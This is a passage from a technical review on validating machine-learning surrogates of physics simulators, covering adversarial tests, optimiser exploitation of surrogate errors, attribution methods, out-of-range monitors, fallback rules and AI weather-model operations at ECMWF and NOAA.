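| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Active learning searches for inputs that cause large errors in the current network, simulates them, adds them to the training data and retrains. It used no extra simulations here but needed about 28 rounds of attack and retraining, which would take a lot of computation for a large network. The denoising layer compresses 64 input values to 32 and blends the result with the original. It adds little computation but could remove a real sharp feature. Adding random bumps was the simplest defence and the only one that reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

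The last row cannot be a true worst case. The attacker could add a bump of size zero, so on the same cases the worst error under attack can't be lower than the ordinary error. Either the search missed the worst inputs or the two columns come from different cases. The bumps were also not small, reaching up to 30–60% of the typical peak. Roy and colleagues call the results preliminary because they ran each method once and used the same kind of attack for training and testing.

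Sun found similar gains from training on attacked inputs with recomputed answers. A new attack could then cause only a third as much extra error for Burgers' equation, and less than a fifth as much for flow through porous material. Training on randomly changed inputs while keeping the old answers made the Burgers network nearly five times more vulnerable than it was with no defence. Using recomputed answers somewhat reduced accuracy on the original porous-flow data, and on a two-dimensional fluid problem the computing demands limited Sun to six rounds of training.

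Randomly changing the inputs and recomputing the answers took less compute and did almost as well in some cases. On Burgers inputs similar to the training data, it gave the lowest worst-case error.

### Surrogates that respond too little

Even without an attacker, a surrogate can fail by damping the natural growth of small errors. Suppose a starting temperature error of 0.5 °C doubles every two days in the atmosphere, reaching 4 °C after six days. If differences between a surrogate's forecasts double only every four days, they reach 1.4 °C in the same time. An ensemble built by varying the surrogate's starting state would then be far too narrow. Suppose also that the forecast is 36 °C and a public agency issues a warning when the chance of passing 40 °C is at least 5%. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 °C gives a 16% chance, but a standard deviation of 1.4 °C gives 0.2%,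 so an agency relying on the surrogate would not issue a warning.

Training on squared error makes a surrogate likely to damp small input changes, because it smooths out small weather features, where errors usually grow fastest. Arif and colleagues note that FourCastNet's average forecast hardly changed when its developers added random noise of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 6 °C for temperature, to the starting state. They read this as robustness, but it could also be damping. The evidence is weak either way, because the real atmosphere also quickly smooths noise that differs from one grid cell to the next, and averaging many forecasts hides how far they spread apart.

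A validator should run pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states in both the surrogate and a physics-based model, then compare how quickly the forecasts in each pair diverge. A score based only on how much the surrogate's own output changes would favor a surrogate that damps small differences, even when they should grow.

### Optimisers that exploit a surrogate's mistakes

Design software can find a surrogate's errors as effectively as an attacker can. An optimiser that minimises the surrogate's prediction step by step tends to choose designs whose values the surrogate underestimates, just as picking the lowest of 1,000 predictions does. Near the best design, the simulator's output changes little from one design to the next, so the surrogate's error largely determines where the search goes.

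Take an invented MRI example. A scanner with eight transmit channels has 15 drive settings to choose, eight amplitudes and seven relative phases. According to the simulator, peak SAR is 5 W/kg at the best settings and rises by x² when a setting moves a distance x away. The surrogate adds a small error of −0.6x for each setting, so it predicts

s = 5 + Σ (xᵢ² − 0.6xᵢ)

The prediction s is lowest, at 3.65 W/kg, when every xᵢ is 0.3. The simulator gives 6.35 W/kg there, so the chosen pulse is worse than the best one and heats the patient 74% more than predicted. A test at random settings, with each xᵢ equal to 0.3 or −0.3, would find a typical error of only 0.7 W/kg, because the 15 errors partly cancel. The optimiser chooses settings where all 15 errors have the same sign, so they add up to 2.7 W/kg.

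The problem grows with the number of settings. If an optical structure had 140 adjustable permittivity values, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues, the same argument would make the error at the optimum about 12 times the typical random error. A network can be accurate on designs that engineers optimised with a full solver and still have this problem, because optimising with the solver does not steer designs towards the network's errors.

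Engineers can address this by running the simulator on the chosen design. If the result disagrees with the surrogate's prediction, they can add that run to the training data, retrain and search again until the two agree at the new optimum. Keeping the search close to designs they have already simulated also limits the error.

### Finding unseen storms

Meteorologists can use the same kind of search to look for storms that have not happened yet. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for a small change to the starting state that would make NeuralGCM forecast a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered forecast put a storm at the chosen place with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for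 Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close. The method also worked for four other hurricanes.

The storm could be physically possible or a product of the surrogate's errors. The physical evidence suggests it is possible. The storm grew by merging with a trough of cold air in the jet stream, much as Sandy did, and most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather rather than to the hurricane itself. The trough reached −22 °C, about the coldest that weather balloons have recorded in that area at that time of year.

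Hakim and Agrawal also ran the altered starting state in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, which produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa. Each version has its own trained network, so the storm is unlikely to be caused by one particular set of weights. But all three versions use the same physical equations and were trained on ERA5, so they could share an error. The version used for the search has grid cells about 300 km wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

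Only a test in a physics-based model that does not contain the surrogate can show whether a storm is plausible or an artefact. Hakim and Agrawal leave this test, in a high-resolution conventional model, to future work. If the storm forms there too, emergency planners could use it as a scenario, but not to set a 1-in-10,000-year design level, because the search does not estimate how likely the storm is.

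### A test procedure

The steps below use the MRI surrogate as the example.

1. List what can change each input and by how much, such as scanner noise, calibration drift, a 2 mm head movement or tampering. Take the sizes from measurements where possible, and state them in physical units for the values that actually change.

2. Apply random changes of those sizes to held-out patients. Run the surrogate and the simulator on the same changed inputs, and record how much the ratio of simulated to predicted peak SAR rises.

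3. Search for the worst change within the same limits, looking for underestimates. Rerun the simulator during the search if it is fast enough, and otherwise on a wide selection of the inputs the search finds. The result shows only that the worst case is at least this bad. An upper limit requires the worst-case bounds described earlier.

4. Repeat the search with a different method. If it reports a smaller worst error than the unchanged inputs give, the search has failed.

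5. Change one input at a time in both models and compare the responses. A surrogate that responds much less than the simulator has failed, even if its predictions look stable.

6. Run the real pulse-design software through the surrogate for many patients, and simulate every pulse it chooses. Base the safety factor on these pulses as well as on random ones.

7. For a weather surrogate trained on reanalysis, run a physics-based forecast from the same altered state. That forecast can be wrong too, so check against observations how fast real forecast errors grow.

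8. After adding a defence, repeat every step with new cases and an attack that played no part in the training. Check the error on ordinary patients again, because the defence may have used up part of the error budget.

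## What explanations of a black-box surrogate can show

Tests on new patients, warmer seas and altered inputs measure how far a surrogate's outputs go wrong, but they give little indication of why. Many assessors therefore also ask how the network reaches its answers, and Jakeman and colleagues include such an explanation among their 16 recommendations. An assessor may hope to learn that the surrogate relies on the right causes, that it will keep working in new conditions, or that one particular output is correct. Each claim needs its own evidence:

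| Question | Most useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the surrogate rely on the right causes? | Its sensitivities compared with a simulator's; idealised experiments with a known outcome | Whether the simulator is right |
| Will it work in new conditions? | Simulator runs in those conditions | Conditions that nobody simulated |
| Is this output correct? | A rerun on the simulator, or a calibrated error band | Errors that the simulator shares |

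The table leaves out attribution maps, a very common kind of explanation, because they only weakly support any of the three claims.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map divides one prediction among the inputs. Suppose a network forecasts how many degrees above normal tomorrow will be, using

f = 3 × (soil dryness) + 1 × (upper-air warmth)

Today the dryness index is 0.1 and the upper air is 5 °C warmer than normal, so the forecast is 5.3 °C. The gradient, which is the change in output per unit of input, is 3 for the soil and 1 for the air, so the soil looks more important. An attribution instead multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from a baseline. With a baseline of zero, the soil contributes 0.3 °C and the air 5 °C. With yesterday as the baseline, when the dryness was also 0.1 and the air was 6 °C warmer than normal, the soil contributes nothing and the air contributes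 −1 °C. All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most contributions.

Real networks are nonlinear, and explanation methods handle the nonlinearity differently. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over all possible orderings of the inputs.

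Explanations can also be ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Suppose a climate emulator predicts 1 °C of land warming from carbon dioxide alone, and sea temperature rose in perfect step with carbon dioxide in its training data. One version of Shapley values varies the inputs independently and attributes the whole 1 °C to carbon dioxide. Another preserves the correlation and attributes half to each input. An assessor who saw only the second version would miss that the emulator ignores sea temperature.

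These methods also cannot show whether a prediction is correct. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction for the baseline, and the calculation does not use the simulator's value. A map for a SAR prediction that is 30% too low can look as sensible as a map for an accurate one.

### Testing the maps where the right answer is known

To test attribution methods, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made a million synthetic maps of sea temperature, each with 458 grid cells. The output was a sum of one nonlinear function per cell, so they knew every cell's true contribution. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variance in the rest. Integrated gradients and three similar methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. Plain gradients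 measure sensitivity, and their correlation was about zero, so reading them as contributions would be misleading. One common rule for relevance propagation lost the signs of the contributions, and in one example it gave the Atlantic a positive contribution when the Atlantic had lowered the output.

The test was easy because the contributions simply added up. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) then used a convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, to judge whether circles or squares covered more of a picture. The network was right more than 99% of the time. In the examples examined, integrated gradients now reached a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the sign-losing rule and 0.8 to 0.9 for a mixture of two propagation rules.

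They also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. Several methods, including integrated gradients, then gave the insides of the shapes no importance. Converting kelvin to Celsius is the same kind of shift. On a real task, counting atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather, some methods produced noise and others highlighted different regions, and without a known answer nobody could say which explanation was right.

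Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and used the equations to calculate the correct explanation of each type. The network captured 99.99% of the variance, but its explanations were furthest from the correct ones in the calm parts of the system, where its forecasts tended to be best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Good scores on quiet days are therefore poor evidence that a weather surrogate has learned the dynamics.

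### Comparing sensitivities with a physical model's

Gradients have one advantage over the other methods because they can be checked independently against a simulator. Meteorologists have long used adjoint models, which run a simulator's linearised equations backwards to find how one output depends on every input. The software used to train a neural network calculates the same dependence for the network automatically.

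*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for Cyclone Xynthia, 36 hours ahead. The patterns were very similar, and in both models the storm's growth depended mainly on the same narrow band of moist air. This is encouraging but covers only one storm. Tian and colleagues (2026), whose work Higgs and colleagues review, got worse results from GraphCast and NeuralGCM. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large and lacked the expected pattern upwind, while NeuralGCM's varied noisily from one height to the next.

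Differences in grid or variables between the network and the physical model can cause part of such a disagreement. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, ruled out this cause by training four networks on one simulator of a fluid heated from below and comparing them with that simulator's own adjoint. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps.

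| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Error in sensitivities | Similarity of pattern (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | 0.3 |

A map of zeros would have a sensitivity error of exactly 1, so three of the four networks did worse than assuming that no input affects the output. These errors affected the networks' responses when the researchers gave them and the simulator the same small changes in starting state. The Swin Transformer, second best at forecasting, was the worst at reproducing the simulator's response. An ensemble made by running it from varied starting states would spread in the wrong way.

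Someone validating an MRI surrogate can run an exact version of this check with very little computation. For a fixed body and position, doubling the amplitude of every transmit channel doubles the electric field and quadruples SAR everywhere. A surrogate that takes drive settings as inputs and breaks this rule has not learned how power depends on the drive.

### Idealised experiments

Meteorologists can also test a weather surrogate on situations whose outcome theory predicts. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, each starting from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere unlike any real day. When the researchers added a constant heat source in the tropics, the model produced the wind and pressure pattern that theory predicts near the heating, along with waves that travelled towards the poles. A small disturbance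 on the jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. When they altered only the pressure field, the winds came into balance with it in about six hours. The fourth experiment produced a realistic hurricane.

This is better evidence about causes than an attribution map, because the researchers intervened and knew what effect to expect. Later tests on real storms found weaknesses that the idealised ones did not. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather reproduced Typhoon Khanun's warm core and the balance between pressure and temperature, but its horizontal winds were too weak and it missed the strong vertical motion. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that AI-generated storms looked convincing but lacked the expected balance between wind and pressure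 near their centres.

A model can also pass a balance check while its climate is badly wrong. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026), Pangu-Weather simulated two years and remained at least as well balanced vertically as ERA5. By the second year, its air at about 1.5 km was 8.4 K too cold on average. Cold air takes up less height, and the model's pressure levels had sunk by about the right amount for air that cold. The model passed because its temperature and pressure agreed with each other, though both were wrong.

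### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature will match something recognisable. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compares one feature in GraphCast's eighth layer with the position, intensity and pressure structure of cyclones in 2018 and 2019. Such a match is a correlation and does not establish that the forecast depends on the feature. Fear and colleagues (2025), also in the review by Higgs and colleagues, intervened in a network trained on physics simulations. They could induce or suppress a behaviour such as a vortex by injecting the internal pattern linked to it, or the reverse of that pattern.

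In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, researchers at the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany had AI agents change groups of weights and record the effect on the forecast. In 20 network components, they compared shrinking a group by 10% with a random change of the same size. Shrinking a typical group had a larger effect than the random change in nine components, about the same effect in six and a smaller effect in five.

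The agents mapped ACE2 in the most detail. They ranked its 35 weight groups by influence on a six-hour forecast, and the ranking was almost identical on other dates, with a correlation of 0.998. They then made 41 predictions about the effects of changing six groups over a year, and only 12 came true. Random changes usually shifted the yearly climate about as much as deliberate ones. An input that has little effect on a short forecast can also matter over a longer period. Changing the carbon dioxide input barely affected one six-hour forecast, but in a version of ACE2 trained on a simulator, holding it fixed removed about 86% of a 20-year trend in the height of a pressure level.

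Three edits did reduce errors:

| Model | Edit | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Halve six columns of weights that update high-altitude winds, and hold average pressure steady | Runs lasted 5 to 11 years; the first unedited ones failed after about four months | Some runs became far too cold over the pole |
| DLESyM | Recalibrate part of the ocean network | Global temperature error fell by 35–38% | Each run failed 9 to 26 of 80 climate checks |
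| Pangu-Weather | Adjust the output weights for surface temperature | Cold bias after 60 days fell from 2.09 to 0.78 K | In 10-day forecasts, adding a constant amount of warming at each step did as well or better |

The constant correction requires no theory of why Pangu-Weather cools, so an edit that does no better than that correction is weak evidence that anyone has found the cause. The NeuralGCM and Pangu-Weather edits also changed the final layer, where each row or column of weights belongs to a named variable, whereas weights deeper in the network have no such labels.

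### The case for a readable model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read directly. An explanation that is simpler than the network must differ from it somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. Rudin also disputed that readable models are less accurate, especially when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities.

Some surrogates are simple enough to read directly, including the linear method that beat deep networks on several climate variables and interpolation models with known error bounds. Higgs and colleagues describe a scheme by Horinouchi and colleagues (2025) that predicts whether a typhoon will strengthen rapidly by counting how many of 12 conditions are in their favourable range. A forecaster can see which conditions led to a warning.

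A readable model can still give an incorrect account of the system. In the 2021 test by Mamalakis and colleagues, a linear regression explained only 65% of the variance, and its contributions had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true ones. The explanation of the accurate network was imperfect but closer to the truth, with a correlation of about 0.8.

For a global forecast or a map of SAR, the obvious alternative to a neural network is the simulator itself. But nobody can read a million-line program and foresee a particular storm, so defenders of neural networks can reply that the simulator is hardly transparent either. Higgs and colleagues accept that opacity is arguably common to many complex models, including weather simulators.

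People can check a simulator piece by piece. An engineer can run a Maxwell solver on a uniform sphere, for which an exact solution exists, and confirm that halving the grid spacing shrinks the error at the expected rate. The engineer can also check that setting the conductivity to zero removes all absorbed power. If a climate model produces too much rain, its developers can examine the formula for rain. An emulator has between a million and a billion weights that training adjusted together, so it has no separate term for rain to inspect. The simulator's advantage is smallest for clouds and other processes that it represents with approximate, tuned formulas, and a hybrid such as NeuralGCM lacks this advantage only for those processes.

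### Right statistics, wrong responses

Unlike a simulator's equations, the relationships that a network learns may not be causal, as Jakeman and colleagues point out. An emulator can therefore reproduce the present climate and still respond wrongly when something pushes it. Let x be a sea temperature anomaly that fades at rate a, under random weather of strength D and a steady push f:

dx = (f − a x) dt + √(2D) dW

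where dW is a random step. The variance of x is D/a, and the push eventually warms the sea by f/a. Suppose the real ocean has a = 0.5 per year and D = 0.5, while an emulator has a = 1 and D = 1. Both have a variance of 1 °C², so their temperature records have the same distribution. A push of 1 °C per year warms the real ocean by 2 °C and the emulator by 1 °C.

A careful validator could catch this error, because anomalies last twice as long in the real ocean. Errors caused by unobserved variables are harder to catch. If an unrecorded wind pattern both warms a patch of sea and brings clouds, an emulator may learn that warm water causes clouds. It can match the observed correlation exactly and still wrongly add clouds when an experimenter warms only the water.

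Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, used a simplified mathematical model of the climate and very long training records to test whether a neural network that reproduces a system's statistics also reproduces its responses to forcing. The network reproduced both when it was given every variable. When it was given only some, whether it reproduced the responses depended on which variables the researcher chose and how the network represented the missing ones. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. Falasca also cites an experiment by Van Loon and colleagues, who warmed regions of the sea one at a time in the emulator ACE2. ACE2 reproduces the present climate well, but it got the size of the resulting changes in Earth's radiation wrong.

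Falasca recommends measuring the response directly. The validator runs many pairs of simulations that differ only by a small initial change to variable j, then records the average difference in variable k after time t:

R_kj(t) = (average change in x_k at time t) / (initial change in x_j)

These numbers predict the average response to any small push, so the validator does not need a separate experiment for each one. They do not cover large pushes, so a 4 K warming still needs its own test. The validator should also compare changes in the spread of outcomes, since an emulator can get the average response right and the spread wrong. Both errors would matter equally to the dam engineer, because a wider spread of daily rainfall makes extreme storms more frequent even if the average stays the same.

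## Deciding on use, monitoring inputs and falling back to the simulator

After finishing the checks, a validator must decide whether the surrogate may replace the simulator, screen cases for it, guide the choice of simulator runs or advise a person. A good result on one check does not make up for a failure on another, because each check covers a different way the safety decision could go wrong. The table gives the role the surrogate may still have after each failure. If it fails several checks, the most restrictive role applies.

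| Check | Evidence required | Result that fails it | Role left after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Signed errors in the quantity of interest, especially near the decision threshold | The margins leave no useful range of predictions | Guide |
| Independent test | Whole patients, years or storms, scored once, beside a simple rival | The score collapses when the split is by patient or year | None until someone repeats the test |
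| Error bound | Enough independent cases for the coverage claimed | Too few cases, or a bound too wide to use | Screen, with a generous cut-off |
| New conditions | Simulator runs or observations for every condition in the context of use | Errors in one group, such as large patients, exceed the budget | Replace, with that group excluded |
| Searched cases | Simulator runs on inputs that an optimiser or attacker would pick | The surrogate predicts a safe value and the simulator an unsafe one | Guide, with a simulator run on every final choice |
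| Responses | The surrogate's and simulator's reactions to the same changes | The surrogate's reaction has the wrong sign or size | Advise, for conditions close to the present ones |
| Monitor and fallback | Catch rate on kinds of case that played no part in tuning the monitor | Missed cases exceed the budget, or the fallback comes too late | Advise a person who has independent information |

A surrogate that passes every row may replace the simulator within its context of use. None of the three running examples passes every row. Blanter and colleagues' MRI network has a safety factor based on one body, so for now it can guide the choice of head positions to simulate. ACE2's rainfall has an unknown bias in the far tail, so the dam engineer can use the emulator to choose which physics-based runs to continue. The AI weather ensembles have done well on record heat when checked against weather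 station observations, which supports using them to advise forecasters who also have a physics-based ensemble.

### Monitors for out-of-range cases

A surrogate in use also needs a monitor, a program that flags cases outside the validated range. The simplest monitor checks the context of use. If the scan record shows a child, an implant or an unlisted coil, the scanner can reject the prediction without a statistical test. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to detect.

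Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, adapted the checksum used in data transmission, a number that the sender adds and the receiver can recompute. They trained a network to produce one extra output that should equal a chosen function of its other outputs, such as their sum. A large mismatch suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, and checking for it takes almost no extra time. Their surrogate calculated atomic physics for fusion simulations and had 87 inputs and 85 outputs. With the threshold set so that 99% of ordinary cases passed, the monitor missed 8.9% of out-of-range cases using the plain sum and 3.8% using a sine of the sum. Also rewarding the network during training for mismatches on random inputs well outside the training range cut the misses with the sine to 1.6%.

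If the network's last layer is linear, training can set the extra output's weights to the sum of all the other outputs' weights. The plain-sum check then passes on every input, including those outside the training range. The 1.6% figure is also an optimistic estimate, because the researchers tuned the method on the same out-of-range cases on which they reported results.

Idaho National Laboratory published a monitor called LADDR, which measures how far a new case lies from the training data. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, define the reliability of a prediction as

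R = e^(−2D), with D = √Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/βᵢ

where x′ is the new case, x is the nearest training case and βᵢ sets how fast trust decays along each variable. They accepted predictions with R above 0.5.

The test used a deliberately poor network that predicted peak fuel temperature in a nuclear reactor when one of two coolant pumps slowed down. The pump kept at least 52% of its speed in the training data but fell below 39% in an unseen scenario. LADDR rejected 90% of the predictions that were wrong by more than 10 °C, but also 35.5% of the correct ones. Of the predictions it accepted, 5.5% were wrong.

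The researchers tested LADDR with only three variables, and its threshold does not carry over to larger numbers of them. If a new case differs from the nearest training case by 0.2 scaled units in every variable, R is 0.5 with three variables but 0.02 with 87, so nearly every case would look unfamiliar with 87.

Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) developed SmOOD, a monitor for aircraft design. They reasoned that a simulator's output usually changes smoothly, so a network whose output changes erratically with tiny changes in the input is probably wrong. They measured the average and variance of the network's output changes and gradients around each design, then trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that go with large errors. For three quantities, it caught 73% to 93% of the bad predictions, and 70% to 76% of the predictions it flagged were bad. A rival method that compared each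 prediction with neighbouring designs caught 2% to 10%.

These catch rates are rough because two of the three tests contained only about 22 bad predictions each. SmOOD might miss a surrogate that responds too little to an input, because such a surrogate would look smooth.

Ensemble disagreement flags cases where the members of a deep ensemble give widely different predictions. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on a molecular-flow surrogate with two linked networks, one that compresses the flow field and one that predicts the next time step. They scored it by the chance that a random out-of-range case is rated more uncertain than a random ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

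Six copies of the compression network scored 0.952 on flow from a region far from the training data, but the full chain scored 0.541. The researchers attribute the lower score to a mismatch between the parts, because they trained every copy of the second network on the same compression network. A validator should therefore test the monitor on the complete system. A Gaussian process scored 1.000 in the full chain, but the researchers tuned it to separate these datasets. It also rated a simple, steady flow as more unusual than random noise, so it may reject cases that the surrogate predicts well.

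### How many flags are real

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when out-of-range cases are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are out of range, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In range | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are real, and 5 cases in 10,000 pass unnoticed. An operator who sees about five false alarms for every real one may begin to ignore the alarms, so the fallback to the simulator should start automatically.

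The reruns also limit the speed gain. If T_o is the simulator's time per case, T_s the surrogate's, T_d the monitor's and p the share of cases left to the surrogate, the speedup is

T_o / (T_d + p T_s + (1 − p) T_o)

When the surrogate and monitor take almost no time, the speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of cases not rerun. Rerunning 5.9% of cases therefore limits the speedup to 17, however fast the network is. At 25 minutes per simulated head, the 590 reruns take about 10 days, including more than 8 days for false alarms. Ben Braiek and colleagues' networks alone were 690,000 to 13 million times faster than the simulator, but with reruns the speedup was 14 to 94 times.

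Raising the threshold reduces the reruns but lets more out-of-range cases through. If false alarms fell to 1% and the catch rate to 80%, the speedup would rise to 56, but 1 case in 500 would be out of range and undetected. Even 1 in 2,000 may be too many, because an error budget assumes most failures are small, but the error on an out-of-range case could be any size.

A monitor's published precision, the share of its rejections that were justified, also depends on how common wrong predictions were in the test. In LADDR's unseen scenario, 27% of the network's predictions were wrong, and about half of the rejections were justified. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1% of predictions were wrong, about one rejection in 40 would be justified.

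The share of flagged cases is worth watching. If a hospital began scanning a new group of patients and 20% of cases were out of range, the monitor above would flag 23% of cases instead of 5.9%, and the out-of-range cases it missed would rise to 1 in 100 of all cases.

### Fallback rules and spot checks

A fallback rule should state in advance what triggers it, what replaces the prediction and how quickly. For a design study, the replacement can be a simulator run. A patient in a scanner cannot wait 25 minutes for a simulation, so the scanner needs a precalculated conservative power limit, such as the limit for scanning without head tracking. A weather agency can use a physics-based forecast if one is already running.

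The validator should check that the fallback can handle a surge in flagged inputs. At a 23% flag rate, the 10,000 heads would need 40 days of simulation instead of 10. The fallback must also not depend on a faulty input. If a broken sensor triggered the flag, running the simulator on the same reading won't help.

Rerunning flagged cases gives no information about the cases the monitor misses, so the validator also needs to run the simulator on randomly chosen unflagged cases, as spot checks. In the example above, 300 spot checks would have only a 15% chance of including one of the five missed cases. If 20% of cases were out of range, 300 spot checks would have a 98% chance of including at least one missed case. Spot checks can therefore reveal that conditions have changed, but they cannot protect an individual patient. Some spot checks should target predictions near the decision threshold,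 but the validator should analyse these separately from the random ones.

### Parallel running at weather centres

Weather centres keep a fallback running all the time. ECMWF put its single-forecast AI model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025, and added the AI ensemble on 1 July. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both. Both systems were still in operation in December 2026. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

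NOAA also runs both kinds. Its AI ensemble has 31 members, and a hybrid ensemble that pools them with the physics-based members has 62, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the hybrid consistently beat either ensemble alone in initial tests. NOAA is still investing in physics-based models. CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) describes a new regional one that went into operation in early November.

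Pooling AI and physics-based forecasts can hide a useful warning sign. If 12 of 31 AI members forecast record heat but only 1 of 31 physics-based members does, a forecaster who sees only the pooled chance of 21% won't know that the two systems disagree. An agency should monitor the two probabilities separately, even if it issues warnings from the pooled one.

ECMWF's physics-based system and its machine-learned system, AIFS, are not fully independent, because both start from the same analysis. In 2025, AIFS began to forecast rain at fixed points under clear skies, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The excess was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, explains that a new version of the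 physics-based system had changed the soil moisture in the starting state, which exposed an unphysical link from wet soil to rain that AIFS had learned.

ECMWF corrected the soil moisture on 14 May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner. It then retrained AIFS with the weight of soil moisture in the loss function reduced by a factor of 100, and released the new version on 31 July. The retrained model had equivalent overall skill, so the fault was hard to see in average scores. A simple output monitor that flagged rain without cloud would probably have caught it.

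ECMWF now also runs a real-time model that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. Such a model could help to detect a faulty analysis, though faulty observations would still affect both.

### What to repeat after a change

A surrogate can get worse when the source of its inputs changes, even if no one alters the surrogate. Before ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, started several AI models from two months of the upgraded system's analyses. The physics-based forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS got worse. These three had been fine-tuned, which improves forecasts but makes them more sensitive to the exact source of the starting state.

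ECMWF stopped running the external models and upgraded AIFS on the same day as the physics-based system. NOAA may face the same problem. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes NOAA's AI model as a fine-tuned version of a Google DeepMind model. In April 2026 the National Weather Service, part of NOAA, was consulting on an upgrade to the physics-based model that the AI model emulates.

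To adapt AIFS, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had five months of data from the new system. Fine-tuning on these data alone made the model either overfit or learn too little. Mixing them with older operational data worked better. The researchers then made two comparisons, which a validator should copy:

- The old AIFS on the old analysis against the new AIFS on the new analysis shows what users will notice. Forecasts mostly improved over the first five days, but errors in Arctic surface temperature grew by up to 30%.
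- Both versions on the new analysis shows whether retraining helped. It did.

The first comparison also checked each set of forecasts against its own analysis, so part of the Arctic change may come from the new reference. The losses were smaller when the forecasts were checked against observations. The published scores covered January to March 2026, winter in Europe, and the record heatwave of late June came about six weeks after the switch. A heat-warning agency would have needed to run its own test on past summers.

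How much to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | Held-out tests, error bounds, searched cases and the monitor's threshold |
| New input source or scanner software | Old and new inputs through the unchanged surrogate, then new calibration if errors differ |
| New simulator version | The surrogate's gap to the simulator and the simulator's gap to reality |
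| New patients, region or climate | The context of use, and every check for the added conditions |

Corrections that users apply to the output need the same treatment. ECMWF recalibrates a tool that adjusts rainfall forecasts each time it releases a new version of its physics-based system (ECMWF, *Blog from May, 2026*, 2026). Aircraft engineers interviewed by Ben Braiek and colleagues suggested retraining the network on the designs that SmOOD flags. That is sensible, but those designs can then no longer serve as test cases.

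Users may not get advance notice of a new version. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) is dated 27 July, the same day as the upgrade. An agency should therefore check the version number in each forecast file, which ECMWF's files include, and suspend automatic use when the number changes.

### Records for the next assessor

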